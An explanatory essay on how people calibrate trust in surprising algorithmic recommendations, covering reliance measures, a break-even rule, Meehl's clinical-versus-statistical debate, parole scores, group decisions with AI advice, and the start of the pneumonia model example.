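# How people calibrate trust in counter-intuitive algorithmic recommendations

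## Background: calibrated trust and when a surprising recommendation deserves to be followed

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable something is, both overall and from case to case. Trust in a statistical system is hardest to calibrate when a recommendation looks wrong. Suppose an emergency doctor has examined a man with chest pain and is fairly sure that he strained a muscle and can go home. A program that compares the man's details with those of past patients recommends admitting him and testing for a heart attack. The recommendation may reflect a pattern in thousands of records that no single doctor would notice. It may also be a mistake that is obvious to someone at the bedside but can't be detected from the data. The doctor has a few minutes to decide and usually can't find out first which it is.

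A recommendation is counter-intuitive when it conflicts with what the person receiving it, or that person's profession, expects to be right. People sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little, and did so long before machine learning was common. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

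### What a statistical decision system can take into account

A statistical decision system is a formula or trained model that turns a fixed set of inputs into a prediction or recommendation. It can be as simple as a points score that a nurse adds up on paper, or as large as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Either way, the builders generally collect past cases with known outcomes, choose which details of each case to use, and adjust the formula until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

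A recommendation can't account for facts the system didn't receive. A chest-pain formula might use age, blood pressure, a blood test and a heart tracing. If a patient mentions that he spent yesterday moving a piano, and the formula has no input for that, its recommendation won't change. Researchers use the term "private information" for relevant facts that a person knows but the system did not receive. Private information is the most obvious good reason for an override, which is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

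The outcome a formula predicts is another limit. Its builders need an outcome that the records contain, such as a heart attack diagnosed at the same hospital within thirty days. That is close to what the doctor cares about, but a patient who had a heart attack in another city would be counted as healthy. The formula also depends on the population it was built from. Accuracy measured on patients at a large city hospital may not hold in a rural clinic, where the patients who come in with chest pain, and their reasons for coming, are different.

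Clinicians discussing the same man can ask him another question, or realise halfway through that they have been working on the wrong problem, which the formula doesn't allow. But the formula applies the same weights to every patient, even one who arrives at the end of a night shift, and those weights are based on far more cases than the clinicians have seen between them.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

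Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though everyday speech does not, and they usually cite Lee and See for the distinction. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation, as when a doctor follows a program's advice. Earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to take a risk, and for the risky act itself. Lee and See organised these meanings using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

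Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust or distrust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a hospital may require its staff to use a system that few of them believe in. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

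Researchers still use "trust" and "reliance" loosely. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI advice at the right times. They found no settled set of measures, and they warn that a questionnaire about trust does not measure whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, instead use observed reliance as a proxy for trust, because there is no definite measure of trust itself. This is convenient, but it excludes by definition the case of the hospital worker who follows a system she distrusts.

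Lee and See also describe what makes trust appropriate. Calibration, in their sense, is the match between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a 60% accurate system about as much as a 95% accurate one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Specificity probably matters most for the doctor, because the program might be excellent for men over sixty and poor for young women. A single level of trust, even one that matched the program's average accuracy exactly, would then be too high for some patients and too low for others.

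### Why the rate of following says little

For a yes/no question, four things can happen.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct reliance | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Correct override |

Strictly, underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation that is better than one's own judgement. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a correct recommendation means choosing a worse answer.

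Schoeffer and colleagues show that following a 70% accurate system 70% of the time doesn't ensure good decisions, because the result depends on which recommendations a person follows. Suppose a system makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person follows seven of them. If those are the seven right ones, the person overrides all three mistakes and every final decision is correct. If the person follows all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four decisions are correct. Someone who couldn't tell good recommendations from bad would be correct 58% of the time on average, by following 70% of the right recommendations (49% of all cases) and overriding 30% of the wrong ones (another 9%). That person would do better to follow every recommendation and be correct 70% of the time.

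In one case, the accuracy rate alone is enough to show that a person overrides a system too often. If the system is right 90 times in 100, a person who overrides it more than 20 times must be less accurate than the system alone, because at most ten of those overrides can be correct.

People can also fail to distinguish good advice from poor advice in real decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants chose treatments that the AI had mentioned about as often when its advice was poor as when it was good. Measuring only how often they followed the AI would not have revealed this problem.

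Another difficulty is that people often reach the recommended answer before they see the recommendation. The doctor who was going to admit the man anyway "follows" the program without relying on it. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then let the person revise; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. However, Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no separate first answer, and that people may cling to one once they have given it. Nearly all of the 22 studies also used lay people or paid online workers, who had little at stake and no professional expectations to go against.

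### How far advice moves people

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure influence by degree. The standard measure is the weight of advice, which Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give as

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* has a handy example. A person guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, hears the advice 500 km, and settles on 450. The weight is 50/100, or 0.5. Zero means that the person did not move and 1 means full adoption. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would turn a person who ignored the advice into a division by zero.)

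If two estimates are independent and about equally good, averaging them is sensible because their errors partly cancel. People usually move less than halfway towards an adviser's estimate. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. Participants were responding to the descriptions, so when these were misleading, they gave good advice too little weight or bad advice too much.

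An average weight can also hide what individuals did, a warning that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats from earlier work on advice. A mean of 0.3 might come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopted it fully and seven who ignored it. These two groups would need quite different remedies.

Several terms for biases in this field have narrower meanings than their names suggest. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than human advice that is equally good or worse. Giving an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.3 is not by itself evidence of aversion, because people give human advice a similar weight. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. Experimenters have found both aversion and appreciation, under different conditions.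 Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. A doctor who relies on a program and has stopped reading heart tracings shows automation bias even when the program is right.

### The break-even point

Suppose the doctor is 80% sure that a patient has a strained muscle, and her confidence is accurate, so that of 100 patients she feels this sure about, 80 have a strained muscle and 20 are having a heart attack. The program is right about 90% of patients in each group, and its errors are unrelated to hers. It will recommend admission for 18 of the 20 heart attack patients and, wrongly, for 8 of the other 80. Of these 26 surprising recommendations, 18 are correct, so when she gets one, a heart attack is 69% likely and she should change her mind.

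Now suppose she is 95% sure that it's a strained muscle, and her confidence is again justified. Among 1,000 such patients, 50 are having heart attacks. The program flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 others. Only 45 of these 140 surprising flags, or 32%, are correct, so a strained muscle is still more likely.

In general, write *p* for the person's confidence in her own answer and *a* for the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser gives the opposite answer, the chance that the adviser is right is

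(1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *a*)]

This equals one half exactly when *a* = *p*. The surprising answer deserves belief if and only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the person's confidence.

| The person's confidence | Adviser 70% accurate | Adviser 90% accurate | Adviser 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 86% | 99% |
| 80% | 37% | 69% | 96% |
| 95% | 11% | 32% | 84% |

*Chance that the adviser is right, given that the two disagree.*

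The percentages in the table depend on errors being independent, but the break-even point does not. When two parties disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so whichever is more accurate over a class of cases must also be right in more of the disagreements within that class. Shared errors change how often the more accurate party is right in a disagreement. If the program erred only on patients whom the doctor also misjudged, the doctor would be wrong every time they disagreed.

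The rule does require *a* to be the program's accuracy on patients like this one, about whom the doctor feels this sure, whereas the figure in the brochure is an average over all patients. Private information, such as the piano, doesn't change the program's average accuracy, but it may raise the doctor's justified confidence from 80% to 97%, and a 90% accurate program is then no longer accurate enough to overturn her judgment.

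A person who applies the rule can do better than either party working alone. Suppose the doctor is 80% sure about half her patients and 95% sure about the rest, and her confidence is well calibrated. Alone, she is right 87.5% of the time, and the program is right 90% of the time. If she follows the program for the first half and her own judgment for the second, she is right 92.5% of the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a standard of this kind in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, comparing people with the best performance anyone could reach by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation.

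Measuring people against perfect hindsight makes their trust look worse calibrated. Henrique and Santos propose measuring miscalibrated trust as the gap between the reward a human–AI team earned and the reward it would have earned by making the best possible decision each time. Our 80% sure doctor, following the program through all 26 surprises, is wrong in 8 of them, and each of those counts as overreliance. Yet she had no better policy given what she knew. A hospital that punished her for those 8 errors would teach her to stop following surprising recommendations, including the 18 that were right.

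Whether to follow a recommendation depends on the stakes as well as on how likely it is to be right. A 32% chance of a heart attack is still a very good reason to keep a man for tests, because an unnecessary night in hospital does much less harm than a missed heart attack. The doctor can therefore follow the program more out of caution than trust, while still thinking it is probably wrong.

### What a surprise reveals about the adviser

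The doctor has no reliable figure for the program's accuracy on her own patients. Suppose she thinks the program is equally likely to be 95% accurate or only as accurate as a coin flip. She is 80% sure the patient has a strained muscle, but the program recommends admission.

A good program would disagree with her in 23% of cases: the 19% where she is wrong and it is right, plus the 4% where she is right and it is wrong. A program that guesses at random would disagree half the time, so a disagreement lowers the chance that she has the good program from 50% to 0.23/(0.23 + 0.50), or about 32%. It also raises the chance of a heart attack from 20% to about 40%. The recommendation has therefore made her less sure of both herself and the program. She should still favor the muscle diagnosis, as the break-even rule predicts, because the program's expected accuracy was 72.5%, below her 80%.

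Some loss of trust after a surprise is therefore rational, and the loss should be larger when the person had better grounds for confidence. If the person were justifiably 95% confident, the same disagreement would cut the chance that the program is good to 16%. If they had no opinion either way, the disagreement would leave that chance unchanged.

Philosophers have long worked with models of this type. In one by Bovens and Hartmann, a source either reports the truth or answers at random, and an unlikely claim lowers the probability that it is the truthful kind. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people reason this way about human speakers in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. They asked 131 people to rate a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, then rate it again after reading something he claimed. The speaker, Michael, who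 was a nurse in some versions, recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points, and expected ones raised them by about 0.45. A replication with 79 people found the rise again, but the fall was only 0.2 points, and that result was too uncertain to count for or against the effect. The claims may have been less surprising in the replication, since a separate group found them more convincing to begin with than a similar group had in the original study.

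In a third experiment, 416 people read one claim by a speaker and then rated a second, neutral one, without being told anything about reliability. They found the second claim less convincing if the first had been unexpected than if it had been expected. So the inference seems to come naturally, though these experiments can't show whether it works the same way for a computer program.

Collins and colleagues stress that their participants found the unexpected claims unlikely but did not know them to be false. The inference is weak on this point because it judges a source by the person's own opinion. Two doctors with opposite hunches, each 80% sure, would draw opposite lessons from the same recommendation. One would now put the chance of a good program at 32%, the other at 61%. Collins and colleagues see this as a possible source of political polarization, with each side trusting the other's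 sources less because of what they report.

Misplaced confidence does the most damage when it is repeated over many cases. Suppose the doctor feels 80% sure but is right only half the time about patients of this kind. A 95% accurate program will then disagree with her about five times in ten. If she updates as though she were right 80% of the time, and never learns how the patients fared, after ten patients she will think the chance that the program is good is only 15%, because she attributes her own errors to the program. A colleague who really was right 80% of the time would meet about two disagreements in ten and end up at 87%.

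People discount advice that is far from their own view, even when it is correct. In *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making*, participants estimated apartment prices and then saw advice that was always the actual price. They used the advice less when it was far from their first estimate, although that was when it could have improved their accuracy the most.

Other evidence about the adviser can reduce how much trust falls after a surprising recommendation. Lee and See write that people can know about an automated system's performance (how well it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on several of these is steadier than trust based on one. In the example, a doctor who has seen a good test record from her own hospital might start out 95% sure that the program is the good one, and a single disagreement would then lower her confidence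 only to about 90%.

The most direct remedy is ground-truth feedback, or learning after the decision what the right answer was. The doctor in the earlier example began with even odds that she had a good program, and her estimate fell to 32%. It rises to 66% if the tests show a heart attack and falls to 9% if they show nothing. She gets that answer by morning if she keeps the man in, but she may never hear what happened to him if she sends him home.

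## Parole boards and clinical teams compared with a formula

A parole board gets even worse feedback on its decisions than an emergency doctor does. It may learn, years later, which of the people it released committed new crimes, but it never learns what the people it kept in prison would have done. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked for a way to predict such outcomes from records. Working with the Illinois parole board, he collected the files of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons. He noted 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, then gave him a point for every fact in his favour and used the total as the prediction.

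*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, who could rate a man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain.

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting a violation |
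|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score (cut-off: ten points) | 86% | 51% |

The score was only slightly better than the first psychiatrist at predicting success and only as good as the second at predicting violations. But neither psychiatrist was good at both, and the score also made predictions for the men they called uncertain. Still, about half the men it marked as likely violators kept to their parole, and a board that denied parole to all the likely violators would have kept those men in prison.

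Illinois soon employed sociologists to apply the method to every male prisoner who came before the board, according to Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*. Schuessler records that critics objected almost immediately to Burgess giving every item equal weight, since some items predicted violations much better than others. The inputs were also less objective than the arithmetic. A 1931 model by Clark Tibbitts included "social type", with categories such as "hobo" and "ne'er do well", and most of the early models used race. Stevenson and Cox (2026) connect this early history with eugenics in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*.

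### Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such scattered results into a general question. He came to psychology through Freud and then trained under strict behaviourists in Minnesota, so he had sympathies on both sides. In his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he asked whether a clinician or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same data and there are few possible outcomes. He was comparing ways of combining information, so the data could include a clinician's own interview notes. He left open-ended questions to the clinicians.

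Many of his colleagues thought the comparison made no sense. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport held that the delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not, and that someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients is no guide either. Hill's argument seems stronger, at least against anyone who claims to predict from experience.

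Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, count 20 studies in Meehl's book and report that the statistical method was at least as accurate as the clinicians in 19. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest later review, covering 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no clear difference, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 67 studies they gathered, with statistical methods 13% more accurate in the 48 most careful comparisons.

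A near-tie was about as common as a clear win for the formula. When the two perform about equally, the formula is still the better choice where it is cheaper, but a doctor has much less reason to abandon a firm opinion than the fame of these studies suggests.

In some settings, formulas do no better than people. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. No rule in its comparisons both missed fewer diagnoses and ruled out the disease in more people. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a court and found that risk scores did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse. *Investigating Human + Machine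 Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites a finding by Dressel and Farid that COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice.

These results show that formulas tend to beat experts, but not always, and that calling a rule an "algorithm" doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. They don't refute Meehl, because a doctor at the bedside or a judge in court often has information that the rule lacks, and some rules are poor.

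Recht thinks the usual result follows almost automatically from how researchers keep score. Take all the prisoners whose recorded data are identical, and suppose that a fraction *q* of them reoffend. A method that sees only those data must give them all the same prediction, *p*. If the penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), the average penalty is

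*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best prediction is therefore the group's rate of reoffending, which a statistician tries to estimate from past cases. A clinician with the same data can match that prediction but can't improve on it. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that the choice of scoring rule determines which kind of method will win.

The argument explains why clinicians rarely outperform a formula by much, but it doesn't show that any particular formula has estimated *q* well. A formula may be based on too few cases, or the population may have changed since it was developed. Recht points out that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within a few years. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who knows a relevant fact missing from the data.

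### Why crude formulas do well

The choice of weights mattered surprisingly little, though the critics of Burgess's equal weights had a reasonable point. In a "proper" linear model, a statistician fits the weights to past outcomes. Dawes (1979) examined models that skip this step in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He and Bernard Corrigan took five earlier studies and put all the inputs on a common scale. They then tried equal weights and 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only the direction in which each input should count.

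| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
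| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

*Average correlation between prediction and outcome; 1 would be perfect.*

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and beat fitted weights in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. The main reason is that different weightings of the same inputs give similar answers. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated and equally variable, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes suggests they need 15 or 20 cases per input before they reliably beat equal ones.

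Even a crude formula depends on people to decide what goes into it. Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors rated individual features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same doctors' ratings of the individual features did.

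Dawes's best-known example predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argue from how often they make love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more. (The order of the questions matters, as Harford (2026) warns in *The surprising power of simple predictions*: one woman counted first and then decided to divorce.)

None of this made the formulas popular. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis that had outperformed every clinician tested against it, then dropped it because it made "obvious errors". The errors may well have been real. The clinicians made more mistakes, but theirs were less shocking because they looked reasonable to the people who made them. People who judge a formula by its most embarrassing errors will usually underrate it.

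### What groups do with information

Most of the judges in Dawes's table worked alone. The nearest thing to a group is the admissions committee behind the 0.19 for faculty ratings, a figure that is very uncertain because it covers only 23 students. Real institutions often spread a decision over several people. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* how a parole case in Pennsylvania began with a recommendation from prison staff and then went to a case analyst and an interviewer before the final decision. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl count discussion at case conferences as part of the clinical method too.

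A group can consider things that a points score can't. One member may have noticed that a prisoner stopped writing to his family in March. Another may have a bad feeling about the case and be able to explain where it comes from when pressed. These advantages depend on members telling each other what they know, which they often fail to do.

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. When every member had all the facts, which clearly favored one candidate, 83% of groups chose him. When the experimenters divided his good points among the members, so that each saw only a few, fewer than a quarter of groups chose him. The members could have combined their facts by talking, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew.

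Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes two biases that keep it hidden. Groups discuss shared information more often than private information, and people tend to offer facts that support the option they already prefer. Some members also leave the work to others, or don't like to dissent. A formula has neither bias, since the weight it gives a fact doesn't depend on how many people mention it, but someone must first enter the fact.

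Groups also differ in how well they argue. In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, Meehl (1973) complained that psychiatric conferences were so poor intellectually that they bored him, though he usually found those in neurology and internal medicine stimulating. He said he did not know why, but one possible reason is that a neurologist can often check a guess against a scan.

### The arithmetic of averaging

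Professionals disagree far more than they expect to. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters, the employees who set premiums, each priced the same made-up cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average quote. The median difference was 55%, equivalent to one quoting $7,500 and the other $13,200. Among employees who estimated the cost of claims, the median difference was 43%. When two quotes are as far apart as the underwriters' were, at least one must be badly off, even if the correct premium is unknown. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise", as opposed to bias, which is error in a consistent direction.

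Averaging several opinions reduces noise, but by how much depends on whether the judges err together. Suppose each of *n* judges makes an error with standard deviation σ (roughly, the size of a typical error), and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is *n*σ² from the individual judges plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

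ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With σ = 10 and ten judges whose errors are independent, the variance of their average is 10 and the typical error is 3.2. If their errors correlate at 0.4, the variance is 40 + 6 = 46 and the typical error is 6.8. Ten such judges are about as accurate as two independent ones, and even a thousand would have a typical error above 6.3.

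People who trained at the same school, read the same file and heard the chair speak first will probably make the same mistakes. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose members began with a stronger shared bias made larger errors in all three versions of the experiment. Members of these groups also gave more weight to one another's estimates, so the bias gained influence as they went on. This is a reason to collect written opinions before anyone speaks, though this won't help if everyone arrives with the same wrong idea, as happened with a popular tip in the kitchen game described later.

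A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it has none of this kind of noise, but it can be biased. A formula whose estimates are always 5 too low would do better on any single case than the ten correlated judges and worse than the ten independent ones. Over 1,000 cases its errors would add up to 5,000, whereas the correlated panel's errors, if unrelated from one case to the next, would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 215. An insurance company that cares about its total error might therefore prefer the panel. A prisoner gets no benefit from this canceling, since wrongly releasing one man doesn't make up for wrongly holding another. The formula's constant error is also easy to correct once someone has found it.

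### Broken legs

Meehl gave the classic example of when a person should overrule the formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a table of his past behaviour predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays at home, but the table doesn't record injuries. Researchers now use "broken leg" for any rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out, the clearest form of private information. Grove and Meehl attributed the few studies in which clinicians beat the formula partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having data that the formula lacked.

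Meehl accepted the exception but warned against stretching it. Grove and Meehl explain that the broken leg is so convincing because anyone can verify it, it almost always keeps a person at home, whatever their age or character, and drawing that conclusion requires no doubtful theory. An impression such as "I sense that he is hostile to his father" has none of these properties. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

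A clinician who catches every real broken leg can still make the results worse than the formula's alone if she also sees a few imaginary ones. Suppose that 2 cases in 100 contain a real broken leg, and that the formula always gets those wrong but gets 90% of the other 98 right. Alone, it gets about 88 of the 100 right. If the clinician correctly reverses its answer in those 2 cases, but also reverses it in every tenth ordinary case because she sees a broken leg that isn't there, the two together get only about 82 right. To do better than the formula alone, she would have to imagine a broken leg in fewer than about one ordinary case in 40.

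Meehl proposed recording how often a clinician turns out to be right when she says that a case is different or that she feels surer than usual. This is a fair test, and it may show that her judgement is sound. It is hardest to apply to the rarest exceptions, because she may see only three in a career. Field studies of drivers, packers and merchants, discussed later, come closer to the count that Meehl wanted.

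### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein studied fire commanders who sensed danger before they could explain it, and Daniel Kahneman studied confident people who were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where their views differed and found that they largely agreed. They accept an intuition as skilled if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters usually meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also agree that a person's confidence is poor evidence that the conditions hold.

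An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A poker player can't know the next card but can learn the odds. A professional can also have skilled intuition about one task but not another. An experienced therapist might read a patient's mood very well but be unable to predict whether he will be in hospital in two years, because she sees patients' moods change by the minute but may never learn whether they were later hospitalized.

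Parole meets the conditions poorly because feedback is late or missing and outcomes depend on many things that happen after release. Feedback can also be misleading, because a prediction may help cause its own outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides a table will tip badly, neglects it, and gets the small tip he predicted. Similarly, a parole officer who watches a "risky" man more closely will find more violations.

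### Reasoning from causes

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg object that comparing human judgment with formulas takes too narrow a view of thinking. They argue that statistical learning, including modern AI, relies on past data, while people form causal theories and use them to look forward. A person can reasonably believe something that the existing data count against, and then produce the data that would settle it. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900, respected scientists had good evidence that heavy flying machines would not work. The Wright brothers had a causal theory that divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and they ran experiments on each.

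Meehl's demand for records is a strong reply to this. The Wrights are famous because they were right, and many inventors with equally firm theories crashed. Without a count of both, the example shows that people can be right against the data, but not how often. The Wrights could also test wing shapes in a wind tunnel, whereas a board member with a theory about why one prisoner won't reoffend usually has to decide before it can be tested. The argument has also weakened as a claim about AI in general, because AI models now prove theorems that no one had proved before.

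The argument is still a good one about systems like Burgess's, which can't propose a new variable or run an experiment. It applies most strongly to questions about what to do. A score may correctly predict that a man will reoffend if the board releases him under the usual conditions, without showing whether a job and a room in another city would prevent it. Recht quotes Wang and colleagues' similar complaint that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help anyone discover better interventions. Someone who overrides the score because it doesn't cover such alternatives may fully agree with its prediction.

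### Groups advised by an AI

Boards and teams now often have a prediction in front of them as they talk. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether discussion helps people tell good predictions from bad ones. Online workers predicted whether real defendants from Florida had reoffended within two years. They saw a short profile of each defendant and the prediction from COMPAS. After practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six cases alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed theirs in a chat room until they agreed.

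| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Matched it when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
| Matched it when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Final answer was correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The gap between the second and third rows shows how well people distinguished its correct predictions from its incorrect ones, and it was no larger for groups (8 points) than for individuals (10). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the 30 defendants in the pool, so neither following nor rejecting it could improve anyone's score much.

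In the chat logs, some members let the AI break the tie when they could not persuade each other, which may be one reason why groups agreed with it so often. Using an independent opinion this way is sensible if it is more accurate than a coin flip, but it gave the AI the most influence where the humans were least sure, regardless of how accurate it was on those cases. Chiang and colleagues did not collect answers to the six cases before showing the prediction, so they also cannot rule out that groups would have matched COMPAS more often even without seeing its prediction.

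Discussion had some benefits. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the AI's advice. They were also about equally accurate for Black and white defendants (56.9% and 58.7%), while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants. Groups whose members weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently relied on the AI less, but were no more accurate.

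Natali and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on reliance. When their participants solved logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot, groups relied on it less than individuals did and treated it more like an extra teammate of average ability. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Group members can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle for themselves, but they can't demonstrate to each other that a stranger will reoffend, so a group that disagrees has more reason to use an algorithm's prediction as a tiebreaker.

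There is less evidence from real teams. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child-protection teams that used an algorithm, found greater gains in equity in larger teams but detected no gain in efficiency from team size. Team size varied from day to day, perhaps not at random, so something else about the busier days could explain the pattern.

The formula for averaging also applies to groups of AI advisers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with the help of two AI agents, and were much less likely to reject a correct answer when the agents agreed. How strong the evidence from agreement is depends on ρ. If two systems are each right on 80% of yes/no questions and err independently, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice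 from one, three or five AIs. Three helped more than one on two of the tasks, and five helped no more than three.

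## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula lacked a fact about one man, but in the mid-1990s researchers studying pneumonia came across a missing fact about a whole group of patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes their project, which aimed to predict each patient's chance of dying so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

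The team trained several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts like a points score. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. On a second dataset, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 10.86%, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

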